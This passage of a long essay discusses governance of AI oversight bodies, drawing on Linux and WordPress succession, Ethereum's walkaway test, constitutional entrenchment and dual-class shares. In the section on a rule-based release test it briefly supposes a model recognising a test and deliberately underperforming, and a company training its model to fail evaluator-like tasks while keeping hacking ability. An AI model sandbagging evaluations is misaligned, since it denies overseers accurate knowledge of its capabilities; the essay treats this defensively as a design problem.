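3. The invitees can bring in other maintainers. With the organiser in the chair, they consider how to manage the main copy in the way that best serves the project's long-term health.
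4. Within two weeks, a representative tells the wider community what the next steps will be.

The foundation then takes whatever steps are needed to carry out the plan, with guidance from the board.

Many people expect Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who reviewed the plan, to take over from Torvalds. The plan does not name him or give a reason for leaving him out. A likely reason is that an heir named in 2026 might retire, change employer or fall out with colleagues before Torvalds leaves, whereas each summit produces a new list of invitees. Naming someone now would also give that person some of Torvalds's authority while Torvalds is still in charge.

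Linux's plan has no voting rule or quorum, and no fallback if the meeting can't agree. The two-week deadline is only for announcing next steps, so the group could meet it without having chosen anyone. Nobody is responsible for declaring that the maintainers have become unable to act, which is easy to establish after a death but much harder during a slow decline. Other developers also can't use the procedure to remove a founder who wants to stay, although Python's developers have that power over their council.

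Linux has had one trial run without Torvalds, in September 2018, when he took a break to work on how he treated other developers and Kroah-Hartman finished version 4.19 in his place. The plan cites that release as evidence that others can do the work. It is good evidence about the technical job, but Torvalds was away for only a few weeks and everyone expected him back, so Kroah-Hartman never had to show that developers would accept his final decision when they disagreed with it.

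### WordPress and the founder's keys

WordPress, the software behind roughly two-fifths of the world's websites, shows how much depends on who owns a project's trademark and distribution site. Matt Mullenweg co-founded WordPress in 2003. He also runs Automattic, which sells WordPress services, and personally owns WordPress.org, where most users get updates and add-ons. A nonprofit foundation holds the trademark, but it has licensed the commercial rights to Automattic.

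In September 2024 Mullenweg publicly accused WP Engine, a rival hosting company, of making large profits from WordPress while giving little back and confusing customers about the trademark. Automattic demanded 8 percent of WP Engine's revenue, in fees or in staff time spent on WordPress. WP Engine refused and denied infringing the trademark. Mullenweg then blocked the company from WordPress.org, which disrupted updates for its customers. WordPress.org also took over the listing of one of WP Engine's most popular add-ons.

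WP Engine sued in October 2024, alleging extortion and abuse of power. That December, a federal judge in California ordered Mullenweg and Automattic to restore access and return the listing while the case continued. In September 2025, the judge dismissed several of WP Engine's claims, including attempted extortion, and let others proceed. Automattic countersued the following month for trademark infringement.

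Mullenweg's complaint deserves consideration, because shared software suffers when companies profit from it without helping to maintain it. But he was a party to the dispute and controlled the service both sides needed, and the project had no council or vote that could overrule him, so WP Engine had to go to court. Python's core team collectively has authority over the website, the code repositories and the mailing lists, so van Rossum could not have used them this way after 2018. A founder who leaves an AI oversight body should hand over its accounts, trademarks and data, along with the title.

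### The right to leave

An open-source licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and publish the result, which programmers call forking. The possibility of a fork gives leaders a reason to behave well, even if nobody makes one. Members of Python's council know that if they made enough bad decisions, the core developers could copy the code and carry on under another name. The threat also makes loose rules safer. The Linux plan can do without a voting rule partly because maintainers who reject the outcome can take their work elsewhere.

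Forking is weaker where users depend on more than code. Anyone may copy WordPress, but the copy comes without the trademark or WordPress.org. In January 2025 Mullenweg closed the accounts of several people who had pressed for changes in how the project was run, and invited them to start their own version. In June 2025 some of WordPress's critics instead helped launch FAIR, a project hosted by the Linux Foundation that gives users another way to get updates and add-ons while they keep using WordPress. Its founders evidently thought distribution was the part they most needed to replace.

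Steem's users could leave with a copy of their ledger, but critics of an AI overseer could copy little beyond its published tests. They could not take an evaluator's access to unreleased models or a trust's legal right to appoint directors. Leaving would not protect them either. A programmer who abandons a badly run project no longer has to live with its leaders' decisions, but a dangerous model that a weak overseer has approved can harm people who never used it.

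## Can rules be trusted without trusting the people who wrote them?

People who cannot walk away from a bad AI overseer need some other protection. One possibility is rules so plain that outsiders can check whether the overseer followed them. Blockchain developers have tried to build systems this way for more than a decade. They have got surprisingly far, but the rules still need updating, and everyone else has to trust whoever updates them.

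### Credible neutrality

*Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (Buterin, 2020) applied this idea to what economists call mechanisms. A mechanism turns information from many people into a decision, while giving them a reason to be honest. An auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. Buterin calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it "does not discriminate for or against any specific people".

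A government meets this standard when it grants a 20-year patent for any invention, but not when it appoints a committee to hand out $1 billion for cancer research, even if the committee is scrupulously fair. Most AI oversight bodies look more like the committee, since they rely on experts' judgement.

Buterin argues that people must be able to see that a procedure is neutral. A football referee could toss the coin alone in the dressing room and report the result honestly, but the losing captain would have only the referee's word for it. Because Buterin thinks legitimacy depends on what people expect of one another, each person has to see that the procedure is fair and that everyone else can see this too. He wants the fairness to be obvious even to a poorly informed observer who has heard hostile propaganda. Visible fairness also helps when people leave, because a toss in front of both captains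 works just as well with a new referee.

Buterin gives four rules for designing such a mechanism:

1. Name no specific people or outcomes. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" is neutral, where mining a block means adding a page to the ledger and ETH is ether, Ethereum's currency. "Bob gets 1000 coins" is not neutral, even if Bob is a brilliant programmer who deserves them. The result should come mostly from what participants do.
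2. Publish the rules and let outsiders check that the operators followed them. The inputs can stay private, as in an election with secret ballots and a public count.
3. Keep it simple. If a formula has fifty settings that interact, its designer can probably find some combination that favours a friend. With one or two settings, that is much harder.
4. Change it seldom. People who write a rule today cannot know exactly who will gain from it in ten years. Each revision gives them a chance to look at the current winners and losers first, as politicians do when they redraw electoral districts after every election.

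Buterin thinks a good mechanism needs more than neutrality. He warns that some problems would never get solved if people refused to do anything that can't be done with perfect neutrality. For example, blockchains pay miners by a simple formula but often pay their developers nothing, because it is easier to verify who is a miner than who is a developer. He would accept a less neutral scheme for a while, provided it expires unless people renew it.

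### The walkaway test

A system is credibly neutral if people can see that it is fair today. It passes Buterin's walkaway test if it would keep working as promised after its makers stopped maintaining it. *Ethereum has long talked a big game* (Roberts, 2026) quotes a New Year's Day post in which Buterin applied the test to applications built on Ethereum, saying they should "keep running even if the original developers disappear".

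Later in January he applied it to Ethereum itself, according to The Defiant's *Buterin Calls for Ethereum Updates to Ensure Blockchain Outlasts Its Developers*. He wanted applications to be like a hammer, which is yours once you buy it, rather than a service that stops when the vendor loses interest. Ethereum should therefore reach a point where it can "ossify if we want to", meaning its core rules could stay the same for years. Developers could still make improvements, but Ethereum's value must not depend on features not yet added. Buterin thought this would take several more years of work, including on cryptography that quantum computers cannot break.

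The Ethereum Foundation (2026), the nonprofit that has looked after the project since its early days, made passing the test its "ultimate goal" in a mandate published in March. Its version of the test is more demanding, since Ethereum should "reliably function and evolve" even if the Foundation and today's core developers disappeared tomorrow. Software may be able to keep running without people, but it needs new developers and some way for them to agree if it is to evolve. The Foundation's version brings back the problem of succession, which ossifying was supposed to avoid.

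### How Ethereum has done

Nobody can change Ethereum's rules by decree. Developers agree on a change and release new software, and the people who run the network's computers decide whether to install it. A change that is incompatible with the old rules is called a hard fork, and anyone who refuses it ends up on a separate chain.

The most famous hard fork reversed a theft. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum and had raised ether worth about $150 million. Under its terms, the code overrode any description of it. In June 2016, somebody used a flaw in the code to drain about a third of the money. Developers, with Buterin's support, wrote a change that moved the ether to a new program from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the change in July. A minority thought it defeated the purpose of a blockchain and kept using the old ledger, which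 became known as Ethereum Classic.

The rescue clearly broke Buterin's later rule against writing specific people and outcomes into a mechanism. There was still a good case for it because the network was a year old, the sum was a large share of all ether, and objectors could leave with their holdings intact. But it showed that Ethereum's guarantees held only while enough influential people wanted them to.

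Ethereum's developers have been more reluctant to intervene since then. In November 2017, a user accidentally froze about 500,000 ether belonging to other people. A proposal to unfreeze it by changing the protocol failed after a long argument. The Foundation's mandate now states that "no social layer should override protocol guarantees lightly". The word "lightly" leaves room for another rescue, so users still depend partly on the community's restraint.

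Smaller decisions also rest on informal judgement. In January 2019, the Ethereum Foundation announced that "key stakeholders" had decided to delay an upgrade that was about 32 hours away. Ethereum has no rule for who counts as a key stakeholder. In autumn 2026, developers postponed a trial of the next upgrade after a security firm found that the upgrade would make some existing programs vulnerable. They then rescheduled the trial without changing the protocol. Caution was probably right both times, but no outsider could have worked out either decision from a published rule.

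The Foundation's recent turnover looks at first like a small walkaway test. In 2025, it separated its board from its management and reorganised its protocol developers. In *An update from Tomasz* (2026), Stańczak announced that he was stepping down as co-executive director after about a year and said his ability to act independently there was diminishing. By June 2026, the departures included two co-executive directors and all three leaders of the protocol team, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation cuts 20% of its workforce*. In *The EF's new structure* (2026), the Foundation said it had also parted with 54 other staff that month.

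The ledger kept running throughout. *A more secure Ethereum*, on the project's website, reports that it has run continuously since 2015. The new leaders also got the next upgrade onto a public test network in October. This is good evidence that Ethereum can survive losing its managers, but a weak test of what would happen if the developers disappeared, because the Foundation expected many of those who left to keep working on Ethereum elsewhere.

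Buterin also clearly still has influence, although he cannot change Ethereum's code on his own. He is one of four members of a board that sets the Foundation's vision and acts as "a security council to protect the heart and soul" of the organisation (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). The newest member, a security specialist known as pcaversaccio, came from an advisory group that Stańczak calls "Vitalik's Silviculture Society". Stańczak also credits Buterin's posts in early 2026 with setting a tone for the Foundation.

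Roberts, an editor at *Fortune*, argues that the Ethereum community "will require Buterin's ongoing leadership" to reach a mass audience. He thinks its distrust of authority, including Buterin's own decision to step back, let developers dither over congestion and high fees. He offers little evidence that Buterin's leadership would have fixed these problems sooner. But his complaint is compatible with the ledger's clean record, because a network can process payments well without its founder and still struggle to decide what to build next.

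The Foundation remains influential. It says in the mandate that it cannot force changes to the protocol and wants to reduce its relative influence over time, a policy it calls subtraction. It also admits that many attempts to create alternative stewards for Ethereum have died out. In September 2026, its protocol team of about 60 people graded all 62 changes developers had proposed for a future upgrade. Other developers are free to ignore those grades, but few groups have the expertise to produce a rival set.

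Ethereum currently fails the walkaway test, as Buterin said in January. It cannot safely stop changing yet because its cryptography needs replacing. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* gives 2029 as the target for full protection against quantum computers. In November 2026, the Foundation's researchers called AI a more urgent risk, since models had begun to improve on decades-old algorithms.

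Outsiders' trust in a system may depend on the people who develop it, even when the software can run without them. About a week before Buterin's post on Ethereum, the whole team at the main company developing Zcash, another cryptocurrency, left after a dispute with the board of the nonprofit behind it. The team promised to keep working on Zcash from a new company, but The Defiant reports that the currency lost 20 percent of its value in a day.

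### A release decision by fixed rules

An AI evaluator could borrow some of this. Suppose that an evaluator has the legal power to block the release of a new model if the model is too good at breaking into computer networks. Leave aside who picks and pays the evaluator. The work has five steps, and each combines things that the evaluator can settle beforehand with things that it can't:

| Step | What the evaluator can fix in advance | What needs judgement | What has to stay secret |
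|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | The size of the pool and a random draw from it | Which dangers to test for | The tasks, until the evaluator retires them |
| Setting the threshold | The number itself | How much risk is acceptable | Nothing |
| Running the tests | Attempts, time, tools and computing budget | How to bring out the model's full ability | The company's model files |
| Judging the result | The count | Whether an odd result is valid | The company's name, from the judges |
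| Publishing | The date, the format and a duty to publish | Which details would help an attacker | Those details |

The tasks have to stay secret because a company that knew them could prepare its model for them. But the evaluator could then quietly swap in easier tasks for a company it likes. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, largely solves this problem. Before receiving the model, the evaluator runs the task files through a public formula that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single letter in the files would produce a different string, and with a sound formula nobody can feasibly construct other files that match the original. When the evaluator later retires and releases the tasks, anyone can recompute the string to confirm that they are the same ones, though this doesn't show that the tasks were any good.

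The threshold is the easiest part to make credibly neutral. The evaluator could announce that it will block any model that solves at least 10 of 40 tasks. Choosing 10 over 15 is a judgement about how much danger the public should bear, which no principle of neutrality can settle. But everyone can check that the evaluator announced the number before the results came in and applied it to every company.

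That number means little unless the evaluator also decides in advance how to run the tests. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each task per attempt. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 4 of the 40 and pass. With ten independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, chance of solving each task at least once, so it will solve about 26 and fail. An evaluator that could choose the number of attempts afterwards could reach either verdict without changing the threshold. The evaluator should also take a hash of the model files so that others can check that the company releases the same model.

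Skill is harder to write into rules in advance. An expert who knows how to prompt a model and which tools to give it may get far more out of it than a novice following the same written instructions. This is where losing a founder with unusual expertise is most likely to hurt an evaluator's work. A second team could rerun a random sample of the tests, which would catch carelessness but not a weakness that both teams share.

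Counting solved tasks is mechanical unless the model solves one through a loophole that wouldn't exist in a real network, or recognises the test and deliberately does badly. Somebody then has to decide whether the result counts. The evaluator could give these decisions to a small panel, hide the company's name from it, and make it explain each decision before it learns the total score. The evaluator could also let the panel block a model that passed, but never clear one that failed. That limits favours to friends, but the panel could still block a model out of spite, so the company would need a way to appeal.

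The evaluator needs to publish its results on a fixed date, and the company must not be able to veto publication. Otherwise people will suspect they are seeing only the convenient results. The evaluator can publish the score, the threshold, the number of attempts and every judgement by the panel, while showing the dangerous details only to a second body that can confirm them.

Under these rules, a new director could take over the counting on the first day without being personally trusted, but the panel and the test designers would still have to earn people's trust.

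### Objections

Even a neutral rule embeds somebody's values, and Buterin concedes that neutrality is "never total". For example, an evaluator that tests for hacking but ignores harm to children has made a moral choice, however evenly it treats companies. The Foundation's mandate suggests one way to live with this. It calls the Foundation a credibly neutral steward, but also commits it to censorship resistance, open source, privacy and security, and doesn't allow it to trade them away. An institution can take sides about its purpose and still treat the people it deals with impartially, as long as it is open about both. It then has to defend the purpose on its merits.

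Equal rules can have unequal effects, which is a harder problem. Buterin gives the example of mining rewards, which favour people with access to special hardware and cheap electricity. Similarly, a long evaluation might be a minor expense for a giant company but a serious obstacle for a small one. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would help with the cost but not the delay.

Simple public rules are also easy to game. Tornado Cash, an Ethereum tool that mixes users' funds to hide their origin, let holders of its token vote on how to run it. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle* recounts how an attacker got a malicious proposal through this process and received 1.2 million votes, more than all the legitimate ones. Buterin recommends simplicity mainly to stop designers from hiding favours in the rules, and it does less to stop outsiders from studying the finished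 rules for weaknesses.

An AI company could game the release test by training its model to fail at tasks that look like the evaluator's, while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. Keeping the tasks secret and drawing them from a large pool makes this harder, and the panel's power to block a suspicious pass adds some protection. Both remedies restore some of the discretion that the rules were meant to remove, but this seems acceptable as long as the evaluator publishes how often the panel overrides the count.

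The objection that worries me-too rules least and AI evaluators most is obsolescence.

Rules copied from fields where little changes, such as the offside rule in a new football league, can stay useful for decades. Tests of AI models become outdated much faster, so they could become useless if overseers follow Buterin's advice to change rules rarely.

A program can pass the walkaway test and still be unsafe, because it can keep running exactly as written after the assumptions behind it have failed. For example, on 6 December 2026, the Foundation warned people to treat BN254, a piece of cryptography that Tornado Cash relies on, as insecure, and advised Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds over the following weeks. Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were not at risk.

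An evaluator can keep the same procedure for changing its tests while letting the tests change. It might replace a quarter of its tests every six months, publish its reasons for any new threshold, and apply that threshold only to models that companies submit later. This protects neutrality less well than it would in a large market, because only a few companies build the most capable models, and the people revising a threshold will often know whose model is coming next.

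Some dangers will need a response before the next scheduled revision. The evaluator could have an emergency power to add a test immediately, but the test would lapse after 90 days unless a second body confirmed it. The procedure for making changes needs more protection than any single test, because whoever controls it can eventually rewrite everything else.

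## Which rules should be hard to change, and for how long?

After the founders of an oversight body leave, their successors can undo its safeguards unless some of the rules are hard to change. But the founders will have made some mistakes, and rules that are hard to change will preserve those too. The best compromise is probably to make the body's purpose and amendment procedure hard to change, keep its methods easy to revise, and set an end date for any power given to a particular person.

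### Six ways to protect a rule

Entrenchment is a matter of degree. In American law, as the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, describes it, the scale runs from an executive order, which a president can revoke alone, to constitutional clauses that nobody may amend. Designers have six main devices:

- A supermajority. Article V of the US Constitution normally requires two-thirds of each house of Congress to propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states to ratify it.
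- Repeated votes. Norway's parliament can vote on a constitutional amendment only after the general election that follows its introduction, so voters get a chance to replace the people who will decide.
- Consent of a protected body. Under Article V, no state can lose its equal vote in the US Senate unless that state agrees.
- Delay. A change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election. The same people still decide, but they gain less from deciding in haste, and opponents have time to organise.
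- An unamendable clause. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law bars any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their part in making federal law, or certain basic principles, including human dignity and democracy.
- A sunset clause. This works in the opposite direction, because the rule lapses unless its supporters gather the votes to renew it. Sunsets suit emergencies, and Underhill and Ayres (2022) describe how American officials issued a mass of temporary orders and waivers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

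Germany adopted an unamendable clause after a supermajority requirement had failed to protect its previous constitution. In March 1933, with Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, the Nazis and their allies won the two-thirds vote that the Weimar constitution required for an amendment. They used it to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament.

None of these devices works if the amendment rule is easier to change than the rules it protects. Suppose an evaluator's charter requires 85 percent of members to approve a new purpose, but lets a simple majority amend the clause containing that figure. A group with 51 percent can lower the figure to 50 and then rewrite the purpose. Article V and Article 79(3) both leave some room for this because neither expressly protects itself, though most German constitutional lawyers think that Article 79(3) does so by implication. South Africa's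 1996 constitution addresses the problem explicitly. Changing its founding values takes 75 percent of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces, and so does changing the clause that sets those thresholds. Amending Python's PEP 13 takes a two-thirds vote, and this applies to the amendment rule too because it is part of the document.

Opponents can also get around a protected rule without changing it. In 1801, the outgoing Federalist party in the United States filled new federal courts with judges appointed for life. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans then repealed the law that had created the courts. The trustees of an AI overseer could have equally secure seats and still lose their power if an ordinary vote can dissolve the trust, merge it with another body or cut off its funding.

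### Who can block a change?

If changing a rule takes at least 67 percent of the votes, any group with more than 33 percent can block the change. Raising the threshold to 85 percent lets any group with more than 15 percent block it. Higher thresholds therefore give a veto to smaller groups, whose reasons for using it may have nothing to do with the rule's purpose.

On a small board, rounding makes a large difference:

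| Voters | To pass at 67% | To block | To pass at 85% | To block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 67 | 34 | 85 | 16 |

On a board of five, an 85 percent rule gives every member a veto, because four votes are only 80 percent. On a board of nine, a two-thirds rule requires six votes, but a 67 percent rule requires seven, because 67 percent of nine is 6.03. If an 85 percent rule counts all shares, not just those voted, a meeting with 80 percent turnout can't pass a change even if everyone there agrees.

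Requiring two separate bodies to approve a change makes it harder to force through, but doesn't give every small shareholder a veto. Suppose a change needs 67 percent of the shareholders' votes and the approval of three out of five independent trustees. Shareholders with more than 33 percent can block it, and so can any three trustees. A shareholder with 16 percent can't, though they could under an 85 percent rule. An investor who buys 90 percent of the shares would win outright under the 85 percent rule, but here they must also persuade three trustees, whose votes can't be bought.

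The second body adds little if the same people control both. A founder with 20 percent of the shares cannot block a change through the shareholder vote, but can block it through the trustees if three of them are loyal friends.

Article V of the US Constitution combines both kinds of barrier. An amendment needs ratification by 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 can block it. The 13 smallest states have less than 5 percent of the country's population.

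### How long do constitutions last?

Evidence from national constitutions suggests that high barriers to change are not a reliable way to make an institution last. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, compiles historical data from around the world and finds that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), argues that the main threat is the ambition of presidents and other executives, and finds that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions.

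Constitutions tend to last longer when they are inclusive, flexible and specific. An inclusive constitution is written by an elected assembly or approved by voters, and much of the population has a say in politics afterwards. A flexible one is easy to adjust, by formal amendment or through the courts. A specific one is detailed, which may seem a surprising advantage because people often praise short constitutions. Detail probably helps because bargaining over it forces the parties to settle quarrels early and gives them more to lose if the deal collapses.

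Flexibility helps a constitution last because people who can't amend it may have to replace it. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* links endurance to judicial review and a relatively low threshold for amendment. Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and parliament has amended it hundreds of times, even though it must wait for an election and then find a two-thirds majority.

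The US Constitution has lasted even longer with little of any of the three features. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), a chapter of the same book, compares it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite a lifetime of smoking. The Constitution's long life is therefore not a good reason for an overseer to copy Article V.

These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way, because a peaceful country can safely adopt an easy amendment rule. Survival also isn't always desirable. And an AI overseer faces different dangers from a state, since its funders can lose interest. Still, a founder who wants a charter to last has good reason to let people outside the founding group approve it and to give successors a workable way to amend it.

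### Why do powerful people obey written limits?

A rule on paper cannot stop anyone by itself. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, worried that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. Pointing to the courts doesn't solve the problem, as Levinson observes, because somebody then has to explain why a president with an army obeys judges. He finds several reasons why such limits can hold:

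- Coordination. People who disagree about policy still benefit from a settled way of deciding, and fighting over a new one is costly.
- Repeated dealings. A party that loses an election may accept the result because it expects to win a later one and wants its opponents to accept that.
- Investment. Lobbyists, lawyers and officials spend years learning to work within a system, and that effort would be wasted under another.
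- Feedback. A rule can create its own defenders. American homeowners, for example, protect the tax deduction for mortgage interest.
- Habit. After long enough, people stop thinking of the arrangement as a choice.

Josh Chafetz, another legal scholar, replies that Levinson overlooks morality, since people may also feel obliged to accept what their community has decided.

Levinson thinks these forces protect procedures better than they protect particular outcomes. He imagines a university department with two hostile factions that could never agree on an appointment. Both might still defer to an appointments committee, because each expects to get some of the people it wants and neither knows which will lose more often. By the same reasoning, AI companies may accept a fair procedure for setting safety thresholds more readily than a permanent threshold that one of them expects to miss.

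Some of these forces are weak in AI. Repeated dealings do little to restrain a company that thinks its next release will decide who wins the race. An overseer could rely more on investment and feedback by making its findings useful to insurers, government buyers and smaller developers, who would then object to losing it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) find in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that politicians often entrench policies by means other than formal voting and amendment rules. A founder might likewise protect the overseer better by getting a wide group of people to depend on it than by raising a voting threshold from 67 to 85 percent.

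### Should founders be able to bind their successors?

The best-known case for making rules hard to change comes from *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Someone who expects to be frightened, tempted or short-sighted later can sensibly remove some options now. A company's directors might expect to want to skip testing when a rival is about to launch, so in a quiet year they could give an outside body the power to delay releases.

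In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster doubted that the story of Ulysses extends to politics, because constitution-makers are often trying to bind other people rather than themselves. Their successors never agreed to be bound. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, replies that both sides of this debate wrongly assume a real commitment has to be self-imposed. Even so, successors can reasonably ask why the founders' judgment should outrank theirs, particularly if the founders exempted themselves.

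Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. In a letter to Madison in September 1789, he used mortality tables to work out that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law expire after that period. By coincidence, this is about as long as the typical constitution has lasted. He argued that letting later generations repeal what they dislike isn't equivalent, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can prevent a majority from doing so.

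Jefferson's method gives a much shorter period for an AI overseer. If a tenth of its members leave each year, fewer than half of the original ones remain after seven years, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48.

Madison answered that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and that laws with expiry dates would leave people unsure of their rights. He had already argued in *The Federalist* that a government needs the "veneration which time bestows on everything", and would lose it by appealing to the people too often. This matters more for a new overseer than for an old state. If the overseer's existence is in question every few years, companies may wait for it to expire instead of learning to work with it.

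Melissa Schwartzberg, in *Democracy and Legal Change*, objects to entrenchment because it protects errors. She values changing the law as a democratic activity in itself, and argues that unamendable laws have often served strategic or unjust purposes. Article V of the US Constitution, for example, originally barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause that protected the import of slaves. In March 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Richard Albert (2017), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, likewise sees the power to amend as democracy's best answer to entrenchment, because it gives citizens "the key to unlock their constitutional handcuffs".

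An unamendable clause also increases the power of whoever interprets it. In 1970, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled by five votes to three that an amendment allowing secret wiretaps without the usual recourse to the courts did not violate Article 79(3). Founders who give an overseer an unamendable purpose should therefore care a great deal about who will interpret it.

Schwartzberg's objection is especially serious in AI, because the founders know little about the systems their successors will have to check. A charter might define a dangerous model by the computing power used to train it, for example, and so miss a smaller model that better techniques have made equally capable. But Elster's argument is also strong, because commercial pressure to weaken an overseer is predictable. The two arguments are easier to reconcile if the charter protects some rules more than others.

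### Fixed purposes and adjustable methods

South Africa's constitution has tiers of this kind. Its founding values need 75 percent of the National Assembly, while most other provisions need two-thirds. An AI evaluator could go further:

| Rule | What a change requires | When it comes up for review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and amendment procedure | 75% of the board in two votes a year apart, plus a separate body's consent | Every ten years |
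| Appointments, funding and the duty to publish | Two-thirds of the board, plus the separate body's consent | Every five years |
| Tests and thresholds | A simple majority, with published reasons | On a fixed schedule |
| Emergency powers | A simple majority | They lapse after 90 days unless the separate body renews them |

The exact numbers are debatable, but correcting a bad test should be much easier than abandoning testing. Tiers also let the charter be detailed, as the research on constitutions recommends, without making every detail permanent.

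A scheduled review addresses part of Jefferson's complaint without letting the whole charter expire. New York does something similar by holding a vote every 20 years on whether to call a convention to revise its constitution. Voters said no in 2017, and the constitution stayed in force.

A tiered charter is weakest at the boundary between tiers. If the protected purpose is to test models thoroughly before release, but a simple majority can change the length of the tests, that majority could cut them from ten weeks to two days without changing the stated purpose. The charter can reduce this risk of mission drift by protecting minimum standards along with the purpose, and by letting the separate body decide which tier a disputed change belongs to. But minimum standards can become obsolete too, so there should be few of them.

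A purpose can also be too broad or too narrow to deserve protection. "Making AI beneficial" would allow almost any policy, while "testing chatbots for knowledge of biological weapons" would exclude most of what an evaluator may need to do in ten years.

### Shares that entrench a person

Company founders often entrench their own control instead of a rule. In a dual-class company, the founders' shares typically carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has about 42 percent of the economic rights in SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, but more than 80 percent of the votes. In the paper's sample of American companies going public, the proportion with unequal voting rights rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025.

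Shares with ten votes each let a founder control a company with a small stake. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of the company's shares, and every other share carries one vote, the founder's share of the votes is 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*). This reaches one-half when *s* is 1/11, so a founder who owns just over 9 percent of the company controls it. A founder who owns 1/21, just under 5 percent, has a third of the votes, and one more share lets the founder block any change that needs two-thirds.

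Investors seem to value this arrangement most when a company is young. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) studied American companies from 1980 to 2019 using Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the year they went public, dual-class companies had a Tobin's Q 14 percent higher than similar companies with one class of share. The premium then faded, and after about seven to nine years it became a discount. Only about 20 percent of the dual-class companies gave up their unequal votes within a decade.

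Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that the shares may not cause this pattern. A company that is in great demand when it goes public may get both a high price and permission to keep control, and later become less attractive to investors for other reasons.

Studying companies that switched from one structure to the other deals with some of this problem. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) identified about 230 public companies that had adopted a second class of shares and about 350 that had abolished one. Adopting a second class raised Tobin's Q by 0.21 compared with companies that kept a single class, but the gain had essentially disappeared after ten years. Citations of the companies' patents by later patents rose and stayed higher. Kim and colleagues think that founders put more effort into company-specific projects when nobody can remove them, but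 that they also use their position more for private benefit over time.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that the wider evidence on whether dual-class shares add value is still inconclusive, partly because the companies that use them have changed. In the 1990s many were family and media businesses, while recent ones are mostly founder-led technology companies.

Unequal votes don't seem to keep chief executives in their jobs, either. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) found that chief executives lasted a median of 5.6 years after a dual-class company went public, compared with 4.4 years at similar single-class companies. But the whole difference arose because other firms bought the single-class companies more often. Boards replaced chief executives at about the same rate in both groups. However, a founder who steps down as chief executive can still keep the extra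 votes.

All of these studies measure what matters to investors or inventors, and none measures whether a company kept a promise to the public. But in Kim and colleagues' model, special shares make more sense when a founder's private satisfaction comes from altruism, because less of the value the founder diverts is wasted. This supports trusting a particular founder with control, but the argument weakens when the shares pass to someone else.

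### Ending a founder's power by date or by event

Many dual-class companies have a sunset clause that eventually gives every share the same vote. *Dual Class* (2025) cites figures from the research firm Minerva Analytics showing that almost four-fifths of 259 American dual-class companies had at least one such clause, though usually not on the terms investors prefer. Some clauses take effect on a set date, and others after an event, such as the founder dying, leaving or selling most of the shares.

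A fixed expiry date is simple, and founders cannot avoid it by keeping their shares. Cremers and colleagues favour a vote seven years after a company goes public, in which outside shareholders decide whether to extend the founder's special rights. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, found clauses tied to a date at only 6.4 percent of dual-class companies. They also preferred dates or periodic votes, because most clauses tied to events depended on insiders choosing to sell or transfer their shares.

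Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, reply that any single date is arbitrary. Seven years is far too long if the founder's vision is wrong, and may be too short if it is right. They also warn that an approaching deadline gives founders bad incentives, and doubt that large investors have good enough incentives to vote well on an extension. They prefer sunsets triggered by events that weaken the case for founder control, mainly a big fall in the founder's stake, a transfer of the shares to someone else, or the founder's death, incapacity or departure.

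Kim, Levit and Michaely are also more doubtful about sunsets in their 2026 study, which replaces the 2019 paper. When companies abolished their special shares, valuations fell at first among those without a sunset clause but showed no clear change among those with one. Kim and colleagues suggest that founders who expect to lose control put in less effort from the start, leaving less value to lose. But investors who expected the change would also have had little reason to react when it came, so this is fairly weak evidence against sunsets.

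An AI oversight body should end a founder's special powers on a fixed date, or earlier if an event such as death or resignation comes first. The date ensures that the powers end even if the founder never leaves. If several founders share the powers, the charter should also say how many must remain for the powers to continue. Anthropic's founders, for instance, lose their joint controlling vote once fewer than three of the seven remain for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Unlike the Linux plan, the charter should also name someone, such as a panel of doctors, to judge whether a founder is incapacitated. If the charter allows an extension beyond the date, people the founder did not appoint should vote on it.

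## Who should choose the overseers after the founders' appointees have gone?

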